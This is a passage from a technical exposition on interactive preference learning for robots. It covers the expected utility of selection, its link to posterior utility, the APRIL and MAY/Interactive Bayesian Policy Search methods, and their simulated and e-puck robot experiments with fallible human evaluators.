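Laptops 2 and 3 have the highest expected utility, but together they make a poor recommendation. The editor would choose laptop 2 and the traveler laptop 3, and each would get a utility of 0.6, so the pair's EUS is 0.6. The same pair is perfect as a question, with an EPU of 1, because the answer reveals which kind of customer she is, and the program can then offer her laptop 1 or laptop 4, whichever is worth 1 to her. Laptops 1 and 4 also have an EPU of 1, and their EUS is 1 too, because the customer gets her ideal laptop immediately.

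So a set can be a good question without being a good recommendation. But by the theorem, the set with the highest EUS always has the highest EPU too, so the best recommendation is also the best possible question. The proof takes three steps.

1. For any set, EPU is at least as high as EUS, because the program can always recommend the item she just picked.
2. Take any set $S$ and write down what the program would recommend after each possible answer. Call these recommendations $S'$. Then $\mathrm{EUS}(S') \ge \mathrm{EPU}(S)$, because a customer who picks from $S'$ herself does at least as well as one who gets an item from $S'$ on the strength of an earlier answer.
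3. Let $S^*$ be the set with the highest EUS. Then $\mathrm{EPU}(S^*) \ge \mathrm{EUS}(S^*) \ge \mathrm{EUS}(S') \ge \mathrm{EPU}(S)$, so no other set is a better question.

In the example, the second step replaces laptops 2 and 3 with laptops 1 and 4. Akrour's intuition is that a good recommendation set has to be diverse, which also makes it a good query.

EUS takes much less computation than EPU. For EPU, the program has to search the whole catalog again after every possible answer to every possible question. For EUS, it only has to find which item in the set is best under each $w$, which reduces the computation by a factor of about $n$, the number of items in the catalog. In *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2011) report that finding the best question among 187 items took 1,815 seconds with EPU and 405 with EUS. With 506 items, it took two weeks with EPU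 and two days with EUS. Building the set greedily, one item at a time, took about a second in both cases.

The theorem covers only the value of the next answer. A program that planned a series of questions could do better, but Viappiani and Boutilier consider that impractical for all but small problems. According to *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems*, when planning only one step ahead, no other kind of question with $k$ possible answers is worth more than asking which of $k$ options is best. Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023) later proved in *qEUBO* that EUS and EPU have the same optimum for general distributions over utility functions, including the Gaussian processes that Brochu and colleagues had used.

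### The 75% guarantee

Checking every pair is slow even with EUS, so Viappiani and Boutilier also analyzed a greedy method that starts with the item that has the highest expected utility, then adds whichever item raises the EUS most. If the user's answers are error-free, the resulting pair has at least 75% of the highest possible EUS and at least 75% of the highest possible EPU.

The guarantee depends on two properties. Adding an item to a set never lowers its EUS, and an item adds less to a large set than to a smaller one inside it. To prove the guarantee for pairs, let $\{p, q\}$ be the best possible pair, with an EUS of $V$, and assume that utilities are never negative.

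- $V$ is at most the expected utility of $p$ plus that of $q$, and neither is higher than that of $a$. So $a$ alone is worth at least $V/2$.
- Adding both $p$ and $q$ to $a$ would bring the EUS to at least $V$. One of them must therefore close at least half of the gap between $a$ and $V$.
- The greedy pair is then worth at least $V/2$ plus half of the remaining $V/2$, which is $0.75V$.

In the laptop example, the greedy method starts with laptop 2 or 3 and adds the extreme laptop that complements it. This gives an EUS of 0.8, although 1 is possible.

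APRIL also builds its pair one item at a time, but its first item is always the best demonstration so far. This halves the number of new runs the evaluator has to watch. However, the first step of the argument can then fail, because the best run she has seen need not have the highest expected utility of the runs the robot could show her. If the best run's expected utility is a fraction $c$ of $V$, the same reasoning guarantees only $(1+c)/2$ of the optimum. Suppose two weight vectors are equally likely and the best run so far scores 0 under both. One unseen run scores 10 under the first vector and 0 under the second, and another has the reverse scores. The two new runs together have an EUS of 10, but pairing the best run so far with either of them gives an EUS of 5.

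The 75% guarantee also assumes that utilities are never negative, but APRIL's weights can have either sign. The weaker guarantee holds without that assumption as long as $V$ is positive, but its percentage means little because the scores have no natural zero. The shares in a histogram add up to 1, so adding a constant to every weight raises all scores equally. This changes no preference, but it changes $c$ and therefore the percentage.

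Still, comparing against the best so far has its own justification. With the best demonstration $u_t$ fixed, the EUS of a new run $u_x$ is

$$\mathrm{EUS}(u_x) = \mathbb{E}_w\left[\max(w \cdot u_x,\ w \cdot u_t)\right] = \mathbb{E}_w[w \cdot u_t] + \mathbb{E}_w\left[\max(0,\ w \cdot u_x - w \cdot u_t)\right].$$

The first term is the same for every candidate, so the program picks the candidate with the largest expected improvement. Astudillo and colleagues point out the same connection to expected improvement for their own criterion. Brochu's image gallery measured improvement against a fixed number, the highest predicted value so far. Here the value of the best so far is also uncertain and varies with $w$, as the candidate's value does. In their review of such methods, Astudillo and colleagues call comparing the current best with a promising alternative a primary way of evaluating new options.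 They also show that a popular rule that measures both items against a fixed number can tend to avoid showing the current best again, and may never find the optimum.

### Why the riskiest run can be the best one to show

Suppose that the evaluator's answers have left three equally likely weight vectors, and the robot has found three runs that it could show next.

| Run | Score under $w_1$ | Under $w_2$ | Under $w_3$ | Mean | EUS, shown against the best so far |
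|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best so far | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | |
| A | 6 | 6 | 4 | 5.33 | 5.67 |
| B | 9 | 2 | 2 | 4.33 | **6.33** |
| C | 5.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.97 | 5.03 |

A program that picked the highest expected score would show A. B has the lowest mean of all, and two times out of three the evaluator will find it much worse than what she has already seen. But if she rejects B, she still has the best so far, and the program has lost only one demonstration. If she likes it, the gain is 4. The expected improvement is therefore 4/3 for B and 2/3 for A. (This assumes that a bad run costs nothing except her time, which isn't true of a robot that could break.)

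Picking the most informative question doesn't work here either. Each of the three runs would separate one weight vector from the other two, so each answer would give 0.92 bits of information about $w$, and a rule based purely on information would rank all three equally. C splits the hypotheses the same way B does, with $w_1$ on one side and $w_2$ and $w_3$ on the other, but it can improve on the best so far by at most 0.1.

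C is still useful as a question. If the evaluator prefers it, the true weights are $w_1$ and the program can recommend B. The EPU of showing C is therefore 6.33, the same as for B. But showing B lets the evaluator see the better run right away instead of waiting for another demonstration. EUS improves on EPU here by finding a query that is equally good for learning and also immediately useful.

In this example, requiring the pair to include the best demonstration so far does not lower the EUS. The greedy method would start with A, which has the highest mean, and add B. That pair's EUS is also 6.33.

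### Two spaces

A program can calculate the expected utility of selection (EUS) of each laptop in a shop from a list of the laptops' features. APRIL has to run the robot first, because it chooses among sets of weights for a neural network, while its model of the evaluator's preferences applies to histograms of the behavior those weights produce.

The program can work out what kind of histogram would have a high EUS, but not which network weights would produce it. Akrour and colleagues explain that finding the weights would require inverting the process by which the robot and its surroundings generate behavior. So, as in 2011, the robot has to try policies and score them from its own logs.

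Since the same policy can produce different runs, APRIL defines the EUS of a policy as the average EUS of its runs. This favors erratic policies. Suppose the best run so far scores 5 and a new policy scores 9 half the time and 1 the other half. The evaluator would keep the better of the old and new runs, which scores 9 or 5, so the policy's EUS is 7 even though its average score is only 5. If she sees a good run, it becomes the best so far, but the robot can't repeat it reliably. According to Akrour's later slides, a learner choosing among policies instead of individual runs can only maximize a lower bound on EUS. Scoring each policy by its average run gives such a bound, which would be 5 in this example.

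The other difficulty is calculating the average over $w$. APRIL starts from the version space, the set of all weight vectors that agree with the evaluator's answers so far. The 2011 method used only one of these vectors, which gave a weight of 0 to any state that no demonstration had visited. By considering all of them, APRIL leaves open whether a new state is good or bad. But there may be hundreds of states, each with its own weight, so the program can't calculate the average exactly.

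### The approximate criterion

A candidate run $u_x$ divides the version space into two parts. In $W^+$ are the weight vectors under which it beats the best so far, and in $W^-$ those under which it loses. Because scores are weighted sums, the average score over each part depends only on that part's center of mass, $\bar w^+$ or $\bar w^-$:

$$\mathrm{EUS}(u_x) = P(W^+)\ \bar w^+ \cdot u_x + P(W^-)\ \bar w^- \cdot u_t.$$

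The program needs two centers and two probabilities, and APRIL approximates both.

APRIL finds the centers with the ranking support vector machine from 2011. It adds the imagined answer "the new run wins" to the real answers and solves for the weights $w^+$, then does the same with "the new run loses" to get $w^-$. Each solution corresponds to the center of the largest ball that fits inside its part of the version space. That center is a reasonable substitute for the center of mass when there are not too many dimensions.

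For the probabilities, APRIL uses $1/F$, where $F(w) = \tfrac12\lVert w \rVert^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i$ is the value that the support vector machine minimizes. If a part of the version space is narrow, only large weights can put every winner a full point ahead, so $F$ is high and the estimated probability is low. The approximate expected utility of selection (AEUS) is then

$$\mathrm{AEUS}(u_x) = \frac{1}{F(w^+)}\ w^+ \cdot u_x + \frac{1}{F(w^-)}\ w^- \cdot u_t,$$

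and for a policy the program averages this over several runs.

It is easier to see which candidates get a high AEUS if we assume that no answer needs slack. Then $F(w) = \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2$. The margin, which is the radius of the ball for weight vectors of length 1 when we measure each answer by its difference between histograms, is $m = 1/\lVert w \rVert$. Writing $\hat w = m\,w$ for the unit vector in the direction of $w$, we get

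$$\frac{1}{F(w)}\,w = 2m^2 \cdot \frac{\hat w}{m} = 2m\,\hat w,$$

and therefore

$$\mathrm{AEUS}(u_x) = 2\left[\,m_+\,(\hat w_+ \cdot u_x) + m_-\,(\hat w_- \cdot u_t)\,\right].$$

A candidate therefore does well when the earlier answers leave both a win and a loss reasonably likely, and when the likely winner scores highly in each case. Dividing by $F$ introduces two factors of $m$, one of which cancels the length of $w$ while the other stands in for the probability.

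Before the evaluator has answered anything, the two solutions point in opposite directions along the line between the histograms, and the AEUS is $2\lVert u_x - u_t\rVert^2$. The program therefore shows the run that differs most from the first one. Maximizing the exact EUS would give the same run if every direction of $w$ were equally likely, since the EUS would then be proportional to $\lVert u_x - u_t\rVert$. The 2011 method needed a special rule to get a varied second demonstration.

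The two histograms from the 2011 example can illustrate a choice with one right answer. The run $(0.7, 0, 0, 0.3)$ ranked above $(0.5, 0.1, 0.4, 0)$ and is now the best so far. The robot has found two candidates for the next demonstration, one nearly identical to the best so far and another that spends half its time in a fifth state that no demonstration has visited.

| | Near-copy (0.8, 0, 0, 0.2, 0) | New state (0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0.5) |
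|---|---|---|
| Score with the 2011 weights (best so far: 0.77) | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Margin if it wins, $m_+$ | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Its score in that case, $\hat w_+ \cdot u_x$ | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Margin if it loses, $m_-$ | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Score of the best so far in that case, $\hat w_- \cdot u_t$ | −0.22 | 0.48 |
| AEUS | 0.09 | 0.71 |

The 2011 score ranks the near-copy well ahead of the new run because it gives no value to time in the fifth state. AEUS ranks the new run higher. The support vector machine gives the fifth state a weight of 2.2 if the new run is imagined to win and −0.9 if it is imagined to lose. The program no longer needs a separate exploration bonus, with its own constant to tune, because AEUS already accounts for the possibility that a new state is good.

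The example also shows a flaw. The two values of $1/F$ serve as probabilities, but they add up to 0.67 for the run with the new state and 0.07 for the near-copy, instead of 1. Neither margin can be larger than the distance between the two histograms, so AEUS falls toward 0 as a candidate approaches the best so far, while the exact EUS falls only to the expected score of that best. Dividing AEUS by $2(m_+ + m_-)$ would turn the margins into weights that add up to 1, and the scores would become 0.44 and 0.16. The run with the new state would still score higher, but by a factor of about 3 instead of 8. Without this correction, APRIL keeps some of the 2011 method's built-in preference for anything different.

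Akrour and colleagues acknowledged that AEUS lacks the guarantees of EUS. They left open how close the approximation is and whether the algorithm always converges. APRIL also picks the best candidate among the policies the robot has tried, which may be far from the best possible policy.

### Testing the criterion without a robot

Akrour and colleagues first tested AEUS on an artificial problem with 10, 20, 50 or 100 dimensions to find out how much the approximations reduced performance. In each run they drew a hidden weight vector $w^*$ at random and generated 1,000 candidate vectors whose absolute values summed to 1, as in a histogram. The program picked the candidate with the highest AEUS, a simulated evaluator compared it with the best so far, and the process repeated. They measured success by the true score of the best candidate found, $w^* \cdot u_t$, averaged over 101 runs.

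They compared AEUS with three other ways of picking the next candidate:

- EUS estimated from 10,000 weight vectors sampled from the version space
- a random choice
- Max-Coord, which picks the candidate with the largest single coordinate and never looks at the answers

AEUS came close to the sampled version of EUS, but the match got worse in higher dimensions. Akrour and colleagues attribute this to both methods, since the center of the largest ball approximates the center of mass less accurately there and 10,000 samples cover the space less well. The sampled version is therefore not an exact reference at 100 dimensions.

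Max-Coord did surprisingly well in the first few comparisons, especially in 10 dimensions. This is probably because candidates with one large coordinate have the most extreme scores, good or bad, and the evaluator discards the bad ones. In 100 dimensions, none of the 1,000 candidates is likely to have a coordinate much above 0.1, so this advantage mostly disappears.

The gap between AEUS and random choice also shrank as the number of dimensions grew. Random choice improves steadily in any dimension, since the best of 30 random candidates is usually better than the best of 10. With more dimensions, a method that learns from the answers has to estimate more weights from the same number of yes-or-no replies. This matters for robots because the 2011 experiments had allowed for up to 1,000 sensorimotor states. Real histograms are more structured than random vectors, with many states that a robot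 never visits or always visits together. The number of weights that matter may therefore be much smaller, but the artificial test can't show whether it is.

### Cancer treatment and mountain car

Akrour and colleagues then ran the whole algorithm on two standard simulated problems. They compared it with inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from an expert's demonstration, and with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that adapts the shape of its mutations but doesn't model preferences. They did not compare it with their 2011 method. All results are averages over 101 runs with a simulated evaluator.

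In the cancer problem, a policy decides how much of a drug to give a patient each month for a year. The patient's condition consists of the tumor size $s$, initially 1.3, and the toxicity $z$, initially 0. A dose $a$ between 0 and 1 has the effect $d = 1.2\,(a - 0.5)$, and from one month to the next the two quantities change by

$$\Delta s = -d\,\mathbb{1}[s > 0] + 0.15\max(z_0, z) + \varepsilon,$$

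$$\Delta z = d + 0.1\max(s_0, s) + \varepsilon.$$

A dose above 0.5 shrinks the tumor and raises toxicity by the same amount. Once the tumor is gone, the dose no longer affects its size, and a low dose reduces toxicity. A hazard model determines the probability that the simulated patient dies. The evaluator preferred whichever treatment ended with the lower sum of tumor size and toxicity.

The random term $\varepsilon$ was Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0, 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2. To account for this randomness, the program averaged each candidate policy's AEUS over 11 simulated treatments. That is easy in a simulator, but a physical robot would have to repeat every candidate 11 times before the evaluator saw anything. Akrour and colleagues suggested using statistical "races" to drop unpromising candidates after fewer runs.

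In the mountain car problem, a car in a valley has to reach the top of a hill. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it has to build up speed by rocking back and forth. The evaluator preferred the run that reached the top sooner or, if neither reached it within 1,000 time steps, the one that came closer.

| | Cancer treatment | Mountain car |
|---|---|---|
| What the policy receives | tumor size, toxicity | position, speed |
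| What it controls | dose | acceleration |
| Hidden neurons | 99 | 9 |
| Policy parameters | 397 | 37 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning finds an optimal policy | iteration 2 | iteration 7 on average |
| APRIL catches up | after about 15 iterations | after about 15 iterations |

CMA-ES didn't catch up on either problem in the number of iterations tested. On cancer treatment, it stayed far from the target even without noise and did worse as noise increased.

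The iterations in the table require different amounts of work from a person. Inverse reinforcement learning needs a complete expert demonstration at the start, such as a year of well-chosen doses, and nothing afterward. Each iteration of APRIL needs one yes-or-no answer. Fifteen answers therefore replaced one expert demonstration, which is worthwhile if nobody can provide the demonstration, but not if an expert is available. Akrour and colleagues wrote that "a couple of dozen rankings" are enough to learn a competent policy.

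Inverse reinforcement learning found a good policy more easily for cancer treatment than for mountain car, and Akrour and colleagues suggest why. A good treatment keeps the patient at zero tumor and zero toxicity for many months, so the method learned to give that state the highest weight, and any policy that reached it quickly was good. In mountain car, the run stops when the car reaches the top, so the top never appears in the description of a run. A reward built from the remaining states can only express the goal indirectly, by penalizing all of them. APRIL has a similar problem, because a histogram of the share of time spent in each state doesn't record how many steps the climb took. It has to recognize fast climbs by their mix of positions and speeds, but about 15 answers were still enough.

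Both problems are small, with only two quantities describing the situation at any moment. The networks have far more than two parameters, but the evaluator's answers only have to determine the weights on behavior. The results therefore don't show that 15 answers would be enough for a robot that has eight infrared sensors and must find a partner.

They also depend on an evaluator who never makes a mistake. The random term in the cancer problem changes how the patient responds to a dose, but the simulated evaluator always compares the two outcomes correctly. Akrour and colleagues knew that real preferences would be noisy. They ignored the noise on the grounds that when there are many more sensorimotor states than answers, the answers can't contradict each other, so some weight vector will always fit them.

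That argument shows that the version space won't be empty, but not that it will still contain the evaluator's true weights. If she mistakenly prefers the worse of two runs, the program rules out her true weights and uses wrong ones to choose the next demonstration. It also treats the worse run as the best so far, so later runs have less to beat. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag addressed these mistakes in the next version of the method, described in *Interactive Robot Education*.

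## 2013: mistaken answers and a physical robot

When Akrour and colleagues tried APRIL on a real robot with people as evaluators, they found they could no longer assume every answer was correct. An untrained robot produces one useless run after another, and an evaluator who sees no difference between them may lose interest. She also has to compare each long run with her memory of the best one so far. In 2012 Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli had proposed showing short excerpts instead, but that requires knowing which starting situations are worth looking at.

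Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag described their solution in two workshop papers in 2013. They called the system MAY in *On-board Robot Interactive Training* and Interactive Bayesian Policy Search in *Interactive Robot Education*, but these are versions of one method. Both versions use the same model of how the evaluator makes mistakes, and both papers report the same trial with a physical robot. MAY also lets the evaluator answer that neither run is better. Interactive Bayesian Policy Search samples weights better and includes a proof about how much mistakes can reduce the value of a query.

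### A model of a fallible evaluator

Let $z = w^* \cdot (u - u')$ be the difference in utility between two runs according to the evaluator's true weights $w^*$. The model assumes that she always answers correctly if the difference is at least some threshold δ. Below that, her chance of being right falls in a straight line to a coin toss at $z = 0$:

$$P(u \succ u' \mid z, \delta) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } z \ge \delta,\\[2pt] \dfrac12 + \dfrac{z}{2\delta} & \text{if } |z| < \delta,\\[4pt] 0 & \text{if } z \le -\delta. \end{cases}$$

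For example, with δ = 0.4, she is right 62.5% of the time when the runs differ by 0.1 and 75% of the time when they differ by 0.2.

The learner doesn't know δ. It assumes that every value between 0 and a noise bound $M$ is equally likely and averages over them. For a positive difference $z$ smaller than $M$, this gives

$$P(z) = \frac1M\left[\int_0^z 1\, d\delta + \int_z^M \left(\frac12 + \frac{z}{2\delta}\right) d\delta\right] = \frac12 + \frac{z}{2M}\left(1 + \log\frac{M}{z}\right).$$

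The first integral covers thresholds below $z$, where she can't be wrong, and the second covers thresholds above $z$, where she might be. For a negative $z$, the same formula holds with $|z|$ inside the logarithm. Under this model, she never makes a mistake when the difference is $M$ or more.

Most other researchers used one of two smoother models. The Gaussian model, which Brochu and colleagues used for their image gallery, adds normally distributed noise to the difference. Under the Luce-Shepard rule, the odds of a correct answer grow exponentially with the difference. Both have a noise parameter, set in this table so that they agree with the averaged model at $M/4$.

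| True difference | Averaged over δ | δ fixed at $M$ | Gaussian | Luce-Shepard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $M/10$ | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| $M/4$ | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| $M/2$ | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| $3M/4$ | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| $M$ | 1 | 1 | 0.9996 | 0.996 |

The averaged model is very close to the other two over most of the range. The important exception is the last row, because the Gaussian and Luce-Shepard models leave some chance of a mistake however large the difference.

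Akrour and colleagues preferred their model because the average over δ has an exact formula, so δ doesn't need tuning. Someone still has to choose $M$, but it is easier to interpret than the spread of a Gaussian because it is in the same units as utility. If $w$ has length 1 and the shares in each histogram add up to 1, the utilities of two runs can differ by at most $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. Setting $M$ to 0.71 therefore means that the evaluator never errs when the difference is more than about half the maximum. In their 2017 survey, Wirth and colleagues list only Akrour's own papers as using the model.

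### Recovering from a wrong answer

The learner starts with all weight vectors of length 1 equally likely. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of every $w$ by the chance that an evaluator with those weights would have given that answer:

$$p(w \mid \text{answers}) \propto \prod_i P\big(z_i(w)\big), \qquad z_i(w) = w \cdot (u_i^{\text{winner}} - u_i^{\text{loser}}).$$

APRIL removes a weight vector from its version space if the vector disagrees with an answer, while the 2013 method makes that vector less likely but usually keeps it as a possibility. Suppose only two vectors are left, the true one and a false one, and they predict opposite answers to each question with equally large differences.

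| Answer | Likelihood under the true weights | Under the false weights | Probability of the true weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | | | 50% |
| Wrong, at a difference of $M/4$ | 0.20 | 0.80 | 20% |
| Right, at $M/2$ | 0.92 | 0.08 | 75% |
| Right, at $M/2$ | 0.92 | 0.08 | 97% |

One correct answer on a clear comparison more than offsets the mistake, because a mistake on a close comparison is weaker evidence. Mistakes at larger differences take more correct answers to offset. If the wrong answer came at a difference of $0.9M$, the probability of the true weights would fall to 0.3%, and it would still be only 27% after two correct answers at $M/2$.

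If the difference is $M$ or more, a wrong answer gives the true weights a likelihood of zero, and no later answer can raise their probability again. Similar vectors under which the difference is slightly less than $M$ remain possible, but with very low probabilities. So the method tolerates a mistake only when the difference is less than $M$, which someone has to choose in advance.

The learner also treats δ as new for every answer. Akrour and colleagues rejected a fixed hidden threshold for each evaluator because a single large mistake would then cast doubt on all her other answers. If she errs at $0.9M$, a fixed threshold must be above $0.9M$, so her modeled chance of being right at a difference of $M/2$ would be only about 76%, instead of 92%. With a new δ each time, a mistake affects only that answer. This also seemed more suitable if the evaluator's understanding of the task might change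 or, as Akrour and colleagues added in 2014, if several people took turns.

The drawback is that the learner never finds out how reliable the evaluator is. Even fifty correct answers in a row don't raise its estimate of her reliability. Akrour and colleagues wrote that the robot gradually models the evaluator's competence as well as her preferences, but $M$ stays fixed in their formula, and nothing else in it carries over from one answer to the next. The robot gradually learns only her preferences, under a fixed assumption about her competence.

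A run that the evaluator prefers by mistake also becomes the best so far, but the program won't necessarily return its policy at the end. When she stops the training, the program returns the policy with the highest expected utility given all her answers.

### "Neither is better"

While testing MAY, Akrour and colleagues noticed that the two runs were sometimes equally unsuitable, so a forced choice would be meaningless. They therefore allowed a third answer, "neither is better". The learner records it as two contradictory answers, one favoring each run, so the likelihood of a weight vector is $P(z)(1 - P(z))$. This is 0.25 when the vector gives both runs the same score, 0.07 when the scores differ by $M/2$, and zero when they differ by $M$ or more.

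The learner can therefore get useful information from a comparison that the evaluator finds pointless. If two bad runs differ mainly in which way the robot spins, "neither" suggests that the direction doesn't matter. This inference holds only if she means that the runs are equally good. If she says "neither" because she's bored, the learner wrongly treats the differences between the runs as unimportant to her.

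### Sampling the weights

To choose the next demonstration, the learner has to average over all possible weight vectors. It approximates this average with a large sample of vectors, called particles, drawn uniformly from those of length 1. Each particle has a weight, which the learner multiplies by $P(z_i)$ after every answer.

After many answers, a few particles have nearly all the weight. If each answer halved the number of particles that still matter, that number would fall from 50,000 to about 50 after ten answers and to one or two after fifteen. The sample would then barely represent the remaining uncertainty, and the true weights might not be close to any particle.

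Interactive Bayesian Policy Search solves this by resampling. Akrour and colleagues measure the effective number of particles as $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is particle $i$'s share of the total weight. This equals the full number if all shares are equal, and 1 if a single particle has everything. In their simulations they used 10,000 particles and drew a new set whenever the effective number fell below 2,000:

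1. Start from the particle with the highest weight.
2. Pick a random point near it and scale it back to length 1.
3. Move there or stay, with a probability that depends on how well the two vectors fit the answers so far.
4. Repeat for five million steps and keep 10,000 of the vectors visited.

This is a standard technique called Markov chain Monte Carlo. The new particles cluster where the probability is high, so they can represent small differences between the vectors that are still plausible. MAY didn't resample, which turned out to matter.

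### What mistakes cost when choosing a query

As in APRIL, the learner picks the next demonstration by its expected utility of selection (EUS), which is the expected value of the run the evaluator would choose. A fallible evaluator sometimes chooses the worse run, which lowers the EUS, but Akrour and colleagues proved a limit on how much it can fall.

For a given weight vector, suppose the two runs differ by $z > 0$. If the evaluator picks the wrong one, she loses $z$, and this happens with probability $1 - P(z)$. The expected loss is therefore

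$$\Delta(z) = z\,(1 - P(z)) = \frac z2 - \frac{z^2}{2M}\left(1 + \log\frac Mz\right).$$

When the runs are close, mistakes are common but cost little. When they are far apart, mistakes would be expensive but are rare. The loss is 0.033$M$ at a difference of $M/10$, 0.038$M$ at $M/2$, and zero at $M$, so the worst case is somewhere in the middle. Writing $x = z/M$ and setting the derivative to zero gives

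$$1 - x + 2x\log x = 0.$$

One solution is $x = 1$, where the loss is zero. The other is $x \approx 0.285$, where the evaluator errs about 18% of the time and the expected loss reaches its maximum of about 0.051$M$, or $M/19.64$. Since no weight vector can produce a larger loss than this, neither can an average over all of them:

$$\mathrm{EUS}_{\text{no mistakes}} - \frac{M}{19.64} \ \le\ \mathrm{EUS}_{\text{with mistakes}} \ \le\ \mathrm{EUS}_{\text{no mistakes}}.$$

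The learner would really like to maximize the expected posterior utility (EPU), the value of what it could recommend after hearing the answer. Viappiani and Boutilier's theorem says that the highest EUS equals the highest EPU if the evaluator makes no mistakes. Combining this with the bound, and writing a star for the maximum over all pairs of runs,

$$\mathrm{EPU}^*_{\text{with}} \ \le\ \mathrm{EPU}^*_{\text{no}} \ =\ \mathrm{EUS}^*_{\text{no}} \ \le\ \mathrm{EUS}^*_{\text{with}} + \frac{M}{19.64}.$$

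The first step holds because mistakes can't make a query more valuable. The learner can therefore choose a query as if the next answer were sure to be correct, which is much easier to compute, and the query's true value will be within $M/19.64$ of the best possible. The learner still allows for mistakes when it updates the probabilities.

With $M = 1/2$, the loss is at most about 0.025, on a scale where two runs can differ by up to 1.41. That is small early in training, but once the robot performs well, the remaining improvements may be smaller than 0.025, and the bound is then not useful. The bound also applies to a single query where the learner can choose both runs, whereas the robot always compares a new run with the best so far. It doesn't guarantee anything about how many queries the robot needs or how good its final policy will be.

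### Training an e-puck

Akrour and colleagues tested the method on an e-puck, a small wheeled robot with a camera that took four images per second at 52 by 39 pixels. It had to reach another robot that stood still with its lights on. This was a simplified version of the docking maneuver that had motivated the project.

They replaced the automatic clustering of sensor readings with 16 hand-defined states. Fifteen states combined five levels of distance with three directions, based on the position of the lights in the image, and the last meant that no lights were in sight. The robot could stay still, turn left or right for one time step, or drive forward or backward for three. A policy assigned one of the five actions to each state, so there were about 153 billion policies. The learner also received a table with the probability of getting from one state to another, and used it to compute promising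 policies instead of trying them out as in 2011.

Each demonstration lasted 80 time steps. The evaluator then triggered the robot's front sensors for "better", the back sensors for "worse" or the side sensors for "neither", and put the robot back at the start. The learner represented each behavior by the discounted share of time the robot spent in each state. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the first 20 steps carry almost two thirds of the total weight. $M$ was 1/2, and the learner used 50,000 particles.

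The authors evaluated the robot's behavior themselves. They repeated the training five times, and each time the robot reached its target after five answers. The learned weights of some states between the start and the target rose at first and then fell, because reaching those states distinguished better runs only until the robot could reach the target.

In one run, the evaluator made a mistake on the third answer and preferred a demonstration that spent much less time at the target. The weight for "nothing in sight" rose above all the others, and the policy that looked best to the learner was now a bad one. One iteration later, the learner had recovered. (The MAY paper also blames an evaluator's error for a dip in average performance at the sixth answer, and doesn't explain how this fits with a mistake on the third.)

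This is evidence that the method can recover from a person's mistake, but it's only one mistake. Recovery may have been easier than usual because a bad run had become the best so far, and almost any decent demonstration would beat it. Akrour and colleagues described the task as easy, since the robot could reach the target without losing sight of the lights. With only three directions and five distances, it couldn't practice the precise alignment that docking requires. The evaluators had also designed the method and knew what the robot was supposed to learn.

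### The grid world where a quarter of the runs failed

MAY did worse in a simulated 5-by-5 grid, where the robot had to reach a goal. Each move failed half the time, leaving the robot where it was, and a demonstration lasted 300 steps. The simulated evaluator, which made no mistakes, preferred the demonstration that reached the goal sooner or, if neither reached it, the one that came closer. Akrour and colleagues repeated the experiment 41 times, and only 75% of the repetitions had reached the target behavior after 60 answers.

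They blamed this partly on the particles, which lost their weight too quickly without resampling. During the first 15 iterations, the robot mostly stayed near the start. It then began to visit the right corner more often, as it should, but from iteration 31 on it wandered all over the grid again. The other explanation is that the evaluator cared only about when the robot first reached the goal, so a run that reached it and left was just as good as one that arrived at the same time and stayed. The experiment measured how often the robot was at the goal, which the robot couldn't learn from those answers.

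Akrour and colleagues concluded that an evaluator has to distinguish good behavior from very good behavior, as well as bad from very bad. Every answer was correct by the evaluator's own standard, which was arrival time, but the learner could only represent a weighted sum of the time spent in each state. The noise model assumes that she has some true weights $w^*$ and sometimes misjudges them, so it doesn't cover an evaluator whose preferences don't fit any weights. It's unclear how much of the failure was due to this mismatch, because Akrour and colleagues changed both the particles and the evaluator in their next study.

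### Distrust causes mistakes

That study, which appeared in *Interactive Robot Education* and again in the 2014 paper, kept the grid but gave the simulated evaluator a utility for every cell. The goal was worth 1, its neighbors 1/2, the cells two steps away 1/4 and so on, down to 1/256 in the opposite corner (before the whole vector was scaled to length 1). Staying at the goal now added utility, as did every step toward it.

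The evaluator made random mistakes according to the noise model, with a noise bound $M_E$, and the learner assumed a noise bound $M_A$. A large $M_E$ means an unreliable evaluator, and an $M_A$ above $M_E$ means that the learner underestimates her reliability. Each bound could be 1/4, 1/2 or 1, but $M_A$ was never smaller than $M_E$, which left six combinations. Akrour and colleagues averaged 21 runs for each.

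The evaluator's true reliability mattered most. The robot learned faster from a good evaluator whom it greatly underrated ($M_E = 1/4$, $M_A = 1$) than from a mediocre one whom it judged correctly ($M_E = M_A = 1/2$). According to the 2014 paper, the robot reached the target behavior in 30 interactions. The authors thought this was slow for 25 states and attributed it to the state representation, which doesn't encode which cells are adjacent.

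More surprisingly, the same evaluator made more mistakes when the learner trusted her less. With $M_E = 1/4$, her error rate was higher at $M_A = 1$ than at $M_A = 1/4$. The learner's trust affects her judgment only indirectly, by changing which runs she has to compare.

Some numbers show how much this can matter. Assume that the shares of time add up to 1, as in the e-puck trial, and compare two questions:

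| | Difference in utility | Chance of a mistake if $M_E = 1/4$ | If $M_E = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at the start, or half the time one step closer to the goal | 0.02 | 34% | 44% |
| Always at the start, or half the time at the goal | 0.35 | 0% | 14% |

An evaluator who answers the first question wrong a third of the time never answers the second one wrong. A learner that treats her answers as reliable draws stronger conclusions from each one, so it finds good policies sooner and can show her runs that are easier to compare. A learner that treats them as unreliable keeps showing her mediocre runs, which lead to more mistakes. Akrour and colleagues called this a cumulative advantage or disadvantage. This is also why they considered the beginning the most delicate stage, since all the early runs have low utilities.

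In 2014 they wrote that distrust increases mistakes however reliable the evaluator actually is. The published error curves don't support such a general claim, because they show two levels of trust only for the most reliable evaluator. For $M_E = 1/2$ they show only one curve, and for $M_E = 1$ the learner could not underestimate her reliability.

### How robust was the method?

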